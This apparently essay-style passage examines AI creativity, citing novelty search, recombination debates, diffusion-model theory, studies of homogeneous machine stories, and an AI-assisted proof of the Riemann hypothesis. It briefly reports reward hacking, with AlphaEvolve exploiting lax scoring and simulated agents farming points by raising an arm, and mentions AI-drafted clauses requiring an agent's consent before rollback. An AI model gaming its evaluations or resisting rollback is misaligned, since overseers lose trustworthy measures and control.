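A score can also lead a search into a dead end. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this with simulated robots in a maze. The usual evolutionary search keeps the robots that finish nearest the exit. But the maze had a dead end close to the exit, and robots that went into it scored well and got stuck. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and keeps the robots that finish farthest from where other robots, past and present, have finished. In 39 of 40 runs on a difficult maze, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit. The usual search did so in only three.

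Novelty search worked because the walls limited what a robot could do. Once robots had tried all the easy ways of crashing, they could get somewhere new only by learning to steer. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, novelty search rarely found the exit, since a robot could always reach a new place by wandering farther away. People also had to decide which differences mattered. Lehman and Stanley compared only the robots' final positions, but stories can differ in plot, jokes or spelling, and a program that looked for differences in spelling would soon print random letters.

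The opposite problem arises when a search has a goal but the test for it is poor. EVOC's agents, for example, could earn endless points by raising and lowering one arm. A stronger search finds such loopholes faster. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it exploited weaknesses in the scoring, such as too much tolerance for approximate answers. Mathematicians could spot the trick and write a stricter test. Proofs are safer still, because a computer can check every step.

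Nobody can write a test like that for a good story. Developers can ask people to rate stories, or train a model to imitate their ratings, but a search will find whatever pleases the raters or exploits the model's errors. People have trouble judging stories too, but they can change what they are looking for. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist at 3M, tried to make a strong glue but got a weak one that peeled off easily. A search that scored glues by strength would have rejected it. Years later his colleague Art Fry wanted bookmarks that would stay in his hymn book without damaging it, and the weak glue became the basis of Post-it notes. Novelty search might have kept the glue because it was unusual, but somebody would still have had to think of using it for bookmarks.

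## Whether recombination can produce anything new

Fry's bookmark combined a glue and a slip of paper that both already existed, and few people would say that he therefore invented nothing. Many do say this about AI systems. Their argument usually runs as follows:

1. Generative systems only recombine their training material.
2. Something that is only a recombination is not genuinely new.
3. Human creativity does more than recombine.
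4. So people are genuinely creative and generative systems are not.

An older version of this objection was that a machine is limited by its programmer. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could not originate anything because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. Nobody writes instructions for each sentence a language model produces, so the objection is now that the model is limited by the texts it learned from.

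### Between the examples or beyond them

Language models learn to continue texts the way the original writers did, and they sometimes copy long passages, which gives some support to the claim that they only recombine. In *Creativity in AI*, Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024) find it unclear whether impressive outputs come from a creative process or from memorisation and powerful interpolation. Interpolation means filling in what lies between known examples. For example, a cook who has made a soup with one onion, and again with three, can guess how it would taste with two.

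Taken literally, the charge that machines only interpolate is false. A computer can treat a grey picture of 100 × 100 pixels as a point with 10,000 coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel. A new picture lies between the training pictures only if it is a weighted average of them, so every pixel must fall within the training pictures' range of brightness at that spot. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures made of random pixels. The probability that a new random picture meets this condition is 999/1,001, or about 99.8%, at any one pixel, but only (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, at all 10,000. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) gives the general result that new points almost never lie between old ones unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. It reports that the probability also falls steeply in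 standard datasets as the number of coordinates grows.

But falling outside the range of the training pictures proves little about originality. A picture does so if a single pixel is slightly brighter than in any training picture, and that alone wouldn't make it creative.

The claim is true if "recombine" covers any arrangement of existing pieces. A language model can output only the tokens in its vocabulary, so everything it writes rearranges them, just as a person writing in English rearranges 26 letters.

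### People recombine too

Research on memory makes it hard to say that human creativity does more than recombine what people already know. According to Schacter and Addis's theory, the hunter planned her deer hunt by recombining details she remembered. If that plan was creative, recombination can be enough for creativity.

Those who think people do more than recombine can point to works that seem to go beyond all their sources. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, accepts that many great works remix older ones, but thinks people can also move in an entirely new direction. One of his examples is Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a factory-made urinal that Duchamp signed with a false name and submitted to an exhibition in 1917. The example is awkward because the work's parts are so obviously borrowed. *Fountain* changed people's idea of what could count as art, but it did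 so by recombining things that already existed.

Gabora would probably object that honing transforms an idea rather than just rearranging its pieces. Hassabis's theory also suggests that people need to build a coherent scene, which takes more than having the right memories. These are reasonable points about how people combine things, but neither shows that the result contains anything other than reworked experience. A language model doesn't shuffle finished sentences either.

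A better reply is that people keep getting new material from their senses. Someone tasting a mango for the first time learns something that no arrangement of earlier memories would have given them, while a language model working from a prompt gets only more tokens. This difference matters more for a cook or a painter than for a mathematician, who may have an excellent idea after a week without new experiences.

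The argument therefore depends on what counts as an element. If the elements are as small as letters or remembered details, people also only recombine them, but if they are as large as whole sentences or pictures, generative systems usually do more than recombine them. Defending the argument would require finding an element size at which machines only recombine and people do more.

### Four meanings of "genuinely new"

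The remaining claim is that a recombination can't be genuinely new. We can judge newness by at least four criteria: how small the rearranged elements are, how far the result is from its sources, whether it does something its parts did not, and whether it changes the rules of its field. A recombination often counts as new by some of these criteria but not others, as four cases show.

| Case | Elements | Distance from sources | New function? | New rules? |
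|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutated gene | Single letters of DNA | Often one letter | Sometimes | No |
| Centaur | Half a man and half a horse | Small, since both remain recognisable | Yes, within a story | No |
| New sonnet | Words | Small in form, possibly large in meaning | Yes | No |
| Non-Euclidean geometry | Axioms | One changed axiom | Yes | Yes |

A gene is a long string written in four chemical letters, and a mutation may replace just one letter in the string with another. In one gene for haemoglobin, such a change helps carriers resist malaria, although it causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit two copies. The new gene uses the same four letters and is almost identical to the old one, yet it does something the old one did not.

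The centaur is made of such large parts that anyone can name its sources, but it is still useful to a storyteller because it can both outrun a man and argue with him. A sonnet of about 110 words is made of much smaller parts. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000¹¹⁰, or 10³³⁰, strings of that length. Nearly all are nonsense, so the poet's achievement can't lie in the words themselves. Ord's similar point about ideas is that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, even though the theory is not in the Bible.

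Non-Euclidean geometry came from changing only one of Euclid's axioms, which says that exactly one parallel to a straight line passes through any point not on the line. In the 1820s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently assumed that there was more than one. The angles of a triangle then add up to less than 180 degrees. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes this change of rules as transformational, and a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo as only exploratory. The move was far from what experts expected, but it was legal, so it changed no rules. How far a result is from its sources therefore doesn't determine whether it changes the rules.

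Much of the recombination argument's appeal comes from switching between these meanings. If the elements are small enough, it is true that a system only recombines them. The phrase "nothing new" then suggests that the system's products have no new function or change no rules, but that doesn't follow.

### When products become ingredients

Recombination also becomes more powerful when its products can serve as ingredients. Suppose a cook has ten ingredients and combines them two at a time. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If each pair now counts as an ingredient, the cook has 55, which give 55 × 54 / 2 = 1,485 pairs. All but the original 45 are new, so the stock grows by 1,440 to 1,495. The next round offers 1,116,765 pairs. The cook has added nothing from outside, but most of these dishes could not have been made in the first round. For example, the cook can add yeast to dough only after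 combining flour and water to make it.

Such growth depends on keeping every combination, including the disgusting ones. If only about one pair in 75 worked, as in Little Alchemy 2, the 45 pairs that ten ingredients make would yield less than one useful product on average, and the cook might never get an eleventh ingredient. (Players of the game do better because its designers made many of the early combinations work.) Reusing products helps only if enough of them are worth reusing and somebody can tell which ones are.

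A language model normally doesn't change after training, so it can build on its own output only while that output remains in its prompt. Larger systems such as FunSearch avoid this limit by storing their best results, and some agents save the tools they write. These systems can therefore accumulate products as the cook does, although they still need a test to decide what to keep.

### Searching for new rules

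The pairing rule stays the same however many ingredients there are. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) describes how a search could change its own rules. It starts with a universe, U, of everything anybody could possibly make. A set of rules, R, defines which part of U counts as a particular kind of thing. Boden calls that part a conceptual space. A second set, T, is the creator's technique for getting from one idea to the next, and a third, E, is used to judge which results are valuable.

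For a limerick writer, R might require five lines rhymed in the usual pattern. T might be to start with the name of a town and look for rhymes, and E might be whether an audience laughs. Exploratory creativity then means applying T repeatedly, starting from a blank page, and keeping whatever satisfies E.

Boden had not separated R from T, but Wiggins shows that a writer can fail because of T even when R is fine. If funny limericks exist but none of them starts with a town, the writer is looking in the wrong place and should change T. This may bring great success without changing what a limerick is. If no limerick would make this audience laugh, only a change to R or E will help. The technique may also accidentally produce something that breaks R, such as a limerick with six lines. Wiggins calls this aberration, and suggests that if the audience likes the result, the rules could expand to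 include it.

Because people can write R and T in a formal language, a program can search possible rules just as it searches possible limericks. It generates an altered set of rules, checks that they make sense, and tries them out. Wiggins counts the change as valuable if it leads to at least one new result that is valuable under E. In his account, transformational creativity is exploratory creativity applied to the rules themselves. For example, the chemist August Kekulé proposed that carbon atoms could form rings, when chemists had allowed only chains. His proposal broke their rule but still met their existing standard of explaining the chemical data.

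This weakens Boden's ranking of the kinds of creativity. Changing R may add only one dull item to the space, and somebody may find a masterpiece that everyone else has missed without changing R at all. Whether an idea counts as a transformation also depends on how we describe the rules it started from.

Language models can already carry out a search of roughly this kind. In *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a model separates a problem's fixed requirements, H, from assumptions that it may change, R. Instead of looking directly for a solution *s* to a problem P, it first proposes altered assumptions, R′, and then looks for a solution that fits them:

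*p*(*s* | P, H, R) becomes *p*(R′ | P, H, R) × *p*(*s* | P, H, R′)

For the woman whose deer meat was about to rot, H would require the meat to stay edible, and R might include the assumption that drying takes sunshine. If she drops that assumption, she can smoke the meat instead. The method keeps only changes that preserve the difficulty of the original problem and allow a clearly different set of solutions.

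Dropping an assumption about one problem is a much smaller step than changing a field. Wiggins thinks of R as largely agreed on by people in the field, so a program can propose new rules for geometry but can't adopt them for everyone else. He also thinks that a transformational creator must in some sense be aware of its rules, since otherwise it succeeds only by luck. This may be too strict, because mutation involves no awareness, yet Ord points out that it produced sexual reproduction, which gave evolution a new way of making variants. For a program, awareness might only mean having its rules in a form that it can inspect and alter.

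### The case against AI agents

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) accepts that AI systems produce valuable, novel and surprising things, but argues that they can't yet achieve transformational creativity. Agents run a language model in a loop so that it can use tools, see the results and choose what to do next. The model chooses actions as it chooses words, by predicting what is likely to come next. It learned what is likely from human writing, so it follows established ways of doing things. People supply most of its tools. Some agents write new ones, but they use the same model to do it, and Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that such tools fill gaps in a field without transforming it.

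They express the limit in Ord's terms. If a shaded lamp shines upwards on a wall one metre away, the lower edge of the light follows the curve √(*x*² + 1), where *x* is the distance along the wall and heights are measured from the lamp. Working out the height between two measured spots is interpolation, and working it out farther along the wall is extrapolation. Ord uses "hyperpolation" for working out the height on a different wall, two metres from the lamp, where nobody has measured anything. Somebody might notice that the 1 could be the square of the lamp's distance from the wall, call that distance *y*, and write √(*x*² + *y*²), which describes a cone of light. One metre along the farther wall, the edge would then be √5 metres, or about 2.24 metres, above the lamp, compared with 1.41 metres on the nearer wall. The measurements do not prove this, but a cone is a simpler explanation than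 a curve that happens to contain a 1.

Franceschelli and Musolesi think language models interpolate and extrapolate but do not hyperpolate. They describe how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler cases, and class this as extrapolation. A new programming paradigm, artistic style or non-Euclidean geometry would be a clearer sign of transformation.

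They also say the models lack abduction, the ability to invent an explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, makes this case with Einstein's general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement, and astronomers blamed the one known exception, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that only looked for patterns in data would have had little reason to replace the theory. Einstein began with the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy believes a language model could plausibly have derived the rest of general relativity from Einstein's principles but could not have come up with those principles, because it can't connect symbols to simulated physical experience.

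### Breaking rules in small steps

A model of human writing can produce sentences that nobody has written, because it gives some probability, however small, to almost any string of tokens, including proofs that nobody has found. Its training text also includes work by people who broke the rules, such as Lobachevsky and Einstein, so a good model should sometimes predict rule-breaking. The more serious worry is that a useful break with the rules is too improbable to come up in practice. Generating many continuations and keeping those that pass a test can partly make up for this, but there is no such test for a new style of painting.

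Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that further training has moved away from human habits. This is a large exception, since developers now commonly reward models for reaching correct answers regardless of method.

They also say that transformation requires individual steps that break norms, but the history of geometry suggests otherwise. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that Euclid's parallel axiom was false, hoping to reach a contradiction. This ordinary method of proof led him to many theorems of what we now call non-Euclidean geometry, but he rejected them as contrary to the nature of a straight line. Bolyai and Lobachevsky later accepted such results and built on them. Much of the work was normal deduction, and the crucial change was that mathematicians became willing to keep the results. This also weakens Zahavy's argument, because Saccheri didn't reach his theorems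 by simulating physical experience, which seemed to support Euclid's axiom.

Ord's own work gives another reason for doubt. Some AI systems turn a photograph into a short film, which is hyperpolation because a single photograph contains no information about change over time. They can do this because they trained on the opening frames of many films together with what followed, and Ord thinks they probably learned the skill by interpolating and extrapolating from those examples. Whether the result counts as hyperpolation may therefore depend on whether it is compared with the photograph or with the training data. Language models have likewise trained on many accounts of people generalising a theory in a new direction and might learn to do the same, though nobody has shown that they have.

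### What the mathematical results show

In 2024, Ord thought it suggestive that large AI models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. That is no longer the case. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) a few days after OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems. One concerned joining every pair of points in a group with a line in one of *k* colours. The number of points needed to guarantee a triangle whose sides all have the same colour grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases, and Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this proved in his lifetime.

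He noted that AI had solved almost all of its most famous problems by finding counterexamples, though models could also prove difficult statements. A counterexample usually satisfies existing definitions, so Boden would call finding one exploratory, however hard it was. The pattern has since weakened. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Bringing the ideas together in this way sounds like a very high level of combinational creativity.

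The proof arrived as about 17 million lines of code for a computer to check, with no paper explaining them. A computer check can establish that every step follows the rules of logic, but not whether the proof contains a concept that will change how mathematicians think about primes.

Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that outsiders can't verify that a model's finding is new when they can't search its training data. This is a fair complaint about obscure results, but it is much weaker for problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Without the data, nobody can show that a result only rearranged what the data contained, either.

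Some mathematicians still reserve the transformational part of the work for people. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give authors no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, which would leave them credit for work such as choosing problems, reformulating them and creating concepts. By this rule, the human share shrinks whenever the tools improve, and there are already signs of this. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis earlier in 2026, it failed but unexpectedly made progress on a related question. Anthropic reported that Claude drew on decades of earlier research to raise the share of points proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland took this as evidence that AI can do interesting research and not just solve the problems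 people give it.

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, call transformational creativity "still elusive" for AI. They classified methods by the kind of creativity each should favour, which is weaker evidence than a study of the ideas themselves. But none of the mathematical results clearly contradicts their conclusion. Franceschelli and Musolesi may therefore be right about what agents have done so far, but their argument doesn't show what agents can't do. The record is also very short, and new ideas can take decades to be recognised. Lobachevsky published his geometry in 1829, and most mathematicians took no notice of it until the 1860s.

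## How new the output of generative systems is

Working out how a machine's picture relates to earlier ones need not take decades. For small image generators, researchers can predict a new picture almost pixel by pixel from the training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, began with the puzzle that a diffusion model could never produce anything new if it learned its task perfectly.

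Diffusion models learn to generate pictures by removing noise from training pictures. A model that did this perfectly would weigh each training picture by how likely it is to be the one under the noise, then move the noisy picture towards the likeliest ones. As the picture got closer to one of them, that one would get more weight, until the result was an exact copy. Real models do produce new pictures, so their novelty must come from doing the task imperfectly in some useful way.

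### Pictures made of patches

Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two limits of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. The network changes each pixel using only the pixels nearby, and it treats a patch the same way wherever the patch lies. Different patches can therefore come to resemble parts of different training pictures, taken from any position. The result is a mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together but may come from many sources.

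Suppose the training set has only two pictures, one all black and one all white, and the network processes squares of 3 × 3 pixels. The only requirement for a finished picture is that every pixel match the majority colour of the square around it. A single black pixel on a white background fails because the other eight pixels in its square are white. A vertical stripe two pixels wide passes because each of its pixels shares its colour with at least five of its eight neighbours. In a picture 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap round, each of the 16 pairs of columns can be black or white. Stripes alone therefore give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pictures, and all of them are new except the all-black and all-white ones.

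To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and some trained networks the same starting noise. The only thing they had to measure in the networks first was the size of the patches, which shrink as a picture takes shape. With the best network for each of four collections of small pictures, the formula typically accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in the pixels. It even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which are new but which few people would value. These mistakes happen because a patch late in the process is less than about five pixels across, so one part of a picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

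Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. For one such network, the formula accounted for only 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for a theory of pure copying. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognisable object. The theory therefore explains small, simple networks very well but stronger ones only partly.

Researchers also disagree about why these models work locally. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes a rival view, in which this locality comes from the images rather than the network's design. Neighbouring pixels predict one another well, so a network that could use the whole image might still learn to rely on nearby pixels. If this view is right, something like the patch mechanism could operate in larger systems too.

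The theory is harder to extend to text. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies it to diffusion models that work on tokens, but predicts that the explanation will weaken when the vocabulary is large and the training set small. A 3 × 3 square of black and white pixels has only 512 possible patterns, whereas nine tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 2 × 10⁴² sequences. No training set contains more than a tiny fraction of those sequences.

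### Measuring new text

The most direct way to measure novelty in text is to count the short runs of words that do not occur in the training text. Studies that do this contradict one another. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) describes one which found that professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models, and that training models to suit people's preferences lowered their scores. Another study used a similar measure and found that such training raised models' scores above the average person's. Two more studies warn that these scores don't match experts' judgements of creativity. This is not surprising, since *Macbeth* retold in fresh words would score higher than a completely original plot told in stock phrases.

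Other measures compare meanings. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A text's distance from a reference collection then serves as a measure of its novelty. But nonsense can also score high on this measure. In *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, Ren (2026) points out that white-noise images all differ from one another but contain nothing to grasp, and proposes looking for things that are unfamiliar at first but quick to learn. In one test, a small program tried to reproduce images before and after a little practice. Korean letters were about as unfamiliar to it as digits mixed with noise, but it improved much more on the letters. This criterion rules out noise, but an advertising jingle could also meet it.

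A single score also does not show what is new about a story. *GENIE* (2026) scores features such as plot, setting and style separately by asking questions about a story and comparing the answers with those for a reference group of stories. Suppose a story takes place in a lighthouse, like three of the four stories in the reference group. Its novelty for setting is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25. If its ending resembles none of theirs, its novelty for ending is 1. An average of the two scores would not show that the ending is newer than the setting. The study's actual reference group was 3,404 stories by 21 language models, so a plot that people have used for centuries could count as new if models rarely use it.

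None of these measures shows how much a system's outputs differ from one another. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats variety as a separate requirement. A model could achieve novelty without variety by repeating one story that is far from any reference collection, or variety without novelty by copying a different old story each time.

### Many authors, one plot

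Machine-written stories are not very varied. D K and Hatzel took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write short stories, and had ten language models write stories from the same prompts. They then showed people three stories based on one prompt and asked which of the first two had a plot closer to the third's. Two people judged each of 100 comparisons and agreed on 86. The table leaves out comparisons in which neither choice shared an author type with the third story in a way that could test the idea.

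| Author of the third story | Choice between stories by | Comparisons | Judged closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person or a model | 11 | The model's, 73% of the time |
| A model | A person or the same model | 7 | The same model's, 100% |
| A model | A person or a different model | 28 | The different model's, 91% |
| A model | The same model or a different one | 18 | The same model's, 89% |

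For a larger comparison, they used software to summarise each story's themes, events and outcome and measure the distances between the summaries. The software agreed with the people's judgements 82% of the time. When a model's story was compared with one by a person and one by another model, the person's was closer in only 9% to 17% of cases. When a person's story was compared with one by another person and one by a model, the other person's was closer in only 31% of cases.

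It may seem odd that a person's story should resemble a machine's more than another person's. Imagine people's stories as points spread round a circle and the machines' stories as a cluster at its centre. Every point on the circle is one radius from the centre. Two points on the circle are closer together than that only if the angle between them is less than 60 degrees, which happens a third of the time if they are placed at random. So a person's story would usually be closer to the machines' stories, even though the machines wrote nothing that was distinctive of anyone. (The closeness of a third to 31% is a coincidence, since stories differ in many more than two ways.)

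D K and Hatzel suggest that stronger models are closer to this centre. They repeated the comparison with a language model as judge, keeping only its most confident answers. In a group with four leading models, another person's story won 7% of the time. In two groups with weaker models, it won 22% and 50% of the time. This was apparently because the weaker models' stories resembled one another but were less like people's.

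The judges in these larger comparisons were language models or relied on them, so they may have responded to a style that machine stories share. The human judgements reduce this concern, although there were few of them. The stories were also only 200 to 300 words long, which limits how different their plots could be. Still, all ten models showed the same pattern, and neither telling a model what to avoid nor making its word choices more random helped much.

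An older comparison has the advantage that its human writers could not have used a chatbot. For *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) collected 250 stories from online workers in June 2019, all about somebody falling in love with an artificial human. In 2023 she gave the same prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which produced 80 stories. Twenty-five of the human stories were about loneliness and 11 were about replacing someone who had died, but none of the models' stories had either theme. The models' stories were more progressive about gender and sexuality and sometimes had inventive twists, but Beguš found their scenarios less imaginative. Both models are now very old, but the newer ones in D K and Hatzel's study have a similar problem.

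### Where the flatness comes from

Part of the sameness comes from the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one model, OLMo 32B, saved at successive stages of its training. The first was trained only to predict text. The next three added, in turn, training on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on rewards for answers that a program could check. Each version continued the same human stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, from several points in each story.

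Li and colleagues measured how evenly a story moves from topic to topic by dividing the standard deviation of the jumps between sentences by their average. A four-sentence story with jumps of 1, 1 and 4 scores 0.71, while one with jumps of 2, 2 and 2 covers the same distance at a steady pace and scores 0. The *New Yorker* authors averaged 0.105. The raw model's continuations were 8% below that, those of the version trained on examples were 15% below, and those from the end of training were 22% below. Surprise, curiosity and conflict also became rarer, and neutral sentences more common.

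The raw model's stories were already flatter than the human ones, so later training explains only part of the gap. The change from the raw model to the next version is hard to interpret, because the raw model received just the start of a story while the others received instructions to continue it. An uneven story also isn't necessarily a better one. But the later versions wrote in much the same style whether they were continuing a *New Yorker* story or an amateur's. In the final version's continuations, the differences in style between the human collections shrank by more than 90%, which is hard to explain as the result of sensible choices about individual stories.

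### Pleasing one reader at a time

D K and Hatzel cite two studies from 2026 in which readers often preferred prose by leading models to human prose, although earlier work found the models far below expert writers. These results are compatible with the lack of variety in machine stories, because a reader who rates one story can't see how much it resembles the others.

The same blind spot affects training. Suppose readers give a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper an average of 8.0 out of 10, and give each of fifty different stories 7.9. A model that is rewarded for one story at a time gets the highest reward by always writing the lighthouse story. The average rating is then a tenth of a point higher, but readers never see the other fifty stories. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that the people who choose between answers during training also prefer familiar text, which would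 make this worse. They also cite an experiment in which writers who used AI produced better stories, but the stories were more similar to each other.

Albalak and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for a particular creative answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer, which will then no longer be new. They trained a second model to write short pieces of advice for the first, and rewarded advice that led to good, unusual and varied answers. Of 64 answers to each prompt, an average of 22.8 were new, good and different from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model directly. "New" here meant only different from a set of reference answers. The advice also helped stronger models that were not part of the training, which gave between 4.5 and 10 times as many distinct answers with it. So at least some of the sameness in models' answers comes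 from how people train and prompt them.

Human stories seem to combine variety with coherence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a study in which Nikolai Ilinykh and colleagues compared 60 human stories about sequences of film images with stories by five models about the same images. They scored coherence by combining five measures, including how steadily characters stay in the story and how often the topic changes. People scored 0.50 and the models between 0.32 and 0.45. A longer prompt narrowed the gap, with people scoring 0.48 and the models at most 0.46.

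The human stories were also less predictable. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each next token, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice between ten equally likely tokens. Measured with one of the models, perplexity was 13.6 for the human stories and between 3.1 and 4.3 for the other models' stories. But language models learn from similar material, so their stories may be predictable to one another for reasons unrelated to originality. The coherence scores suggest that people's stories weren't less predictable merely because they rambled, though these scores came from formulas rather than readers.

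### New code and new laws

Code is easier to judge than fiction, because a computer can run it. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test two of Boden's kinds of creativity, combination and exploration, with 1,859 programming problems. To test combination, it sets problems that require techniques from different areas, such as data processing and network analysis. To test exploration, it takes a problem that a model has solved and forbids the method the model used. If a program sorts a list with a built-in command, the next version of the problem might ban that command, and the one after that might also ban loops.

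A solution's creativity score is its quality (whether it works) multiplied by its novelty (its distance from an earlier solution). Larger models did much better on combination but gained little on exploration. Wang and colleagues explain that larger models make fewer mistakes but also stray less from the usual solutions. For example, a small model whose solutions work 60% of the time and have a novelty of 0.8 would score 0.48, while a larger one whose solutions work 80% of the time but have a novelty of 0.5 would score 0.40. Letting models reason at length before answering helped mainly with exploration.

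The exploration test measures something narrower than Boden's idea. She meant an artist finding new possibilities in a style, whereas the benchmark rules out one possibility after another and the model has to find what is left. The test also compares the model's solutions with a standard one, not with everything programmers have written, so an elegant solution close to the standard one would get little credit. The finding is good evidence that size alone does not make models explore more, but weak evidence about what they could find if asked to search.

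In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) gave language models a subject with few precedents, a constitution for a community of AI agents. In 40 sessions, a model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist and a libertarian, who debated and drafted the text. Ricaud and Galushko then measured how far each of the 627 resulting clauses was from two collections of human law, one of constitutions and the other of rules on digital rights and AI.

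Most clauses combined a familiar right with a technical fact about AI. A clause giving agents the right to collective bargaining was close to both collections because it only replaced workers with agents. A clause giving each agent an encrypted space that only it could open was far from the constitutions but close to digital-rights law. Ricaud and Galushko read it as a new version of the privacy of the home. Some of the clauses farthest from both collections treated returning an agent to an earlier version of itself as a harm that required the agent's consent.

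Distance overstates how new some of these clauses are. One forbids agents from using "irresistible prompt injections" to overcome another agent's will. No constitution contains that phrase, but the idea is close to the old legal concept of duress. Ricaud and Galushko found a limit to the drafts' novelty by reading the clauses rather than measuring distance. Several drafts let agents modify themselves, but treated this as a kind of learning and did not address what would change if a citizen could rewrite its own mind. For example, a court would have to decide whether an agent that had deleted its criminal tendencies still deserved punishment.

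They conclude that the models recombine well but do not transform the law. But they note that human lawmakers mostly borrow from other legal systems, and they did not have people draft the same constitution for comparison. A group of lawyers given the same task and time might not have transformed the law either.

### Proofs nobody had before

Nobody can search everything that people have written or thought, so showing that a story or a legal clause is new to history is nearly impossible. Albalak and colleagues make an exception for known open problems with verifiable solutions. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of these until Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026.

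The proof's correctness is not in doubt. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files of the proof, confirmed that it used only the three standard axioms of the proof-checking language Lean, and checked it with a second, independently written program. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which passed the same kinds of checks.

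The proof builds on a known strategy. Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simpler way to prove some cases of it. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, he constructed a polynomial that was zero at every solution, with each of these zeros counting several times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros counted in this way, so if each solution counts ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

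The obstacle was that mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives. The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, an existing technique that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. For a sum over the powers of primes up to some number X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million.

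Once Alpöge had guided the search to a promising setting, Claude did much of the work, including in parts of the theory that Alpöge says he has not mastered. The strategy and many of the tools were already known, and the main novelty seems to be joining them and finding out how far the chain had to go. This is mostly Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Others will be able to check it better once there is a readable proof.

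Nobody has yet written a complete proof that people can understand. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on thirteen statements that it either takes from the computer proof or leaves to be written up. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs don't qualify. The computer checks settle whether the hypothesis is true, so this dispute is about what mathematicians want from proofs. It matters for creativity because an idea that nobody understands can't yet change how anybody works. But the lack of understanding may be temporary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement from October, and that one of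 them called its implications "staggering".

Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's famous move, the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them. But that move was exploratory in Boden's sense, and the proof may be too.

### Checkers and readers

With a proof checker, failed attempts take little effort to rule out. According to Scientific American, when Claude made its earlier progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, it tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches. None of those failures counts against the result. A novelist could also discard 650 drafts, but somebody with good judgement would have to read them all.

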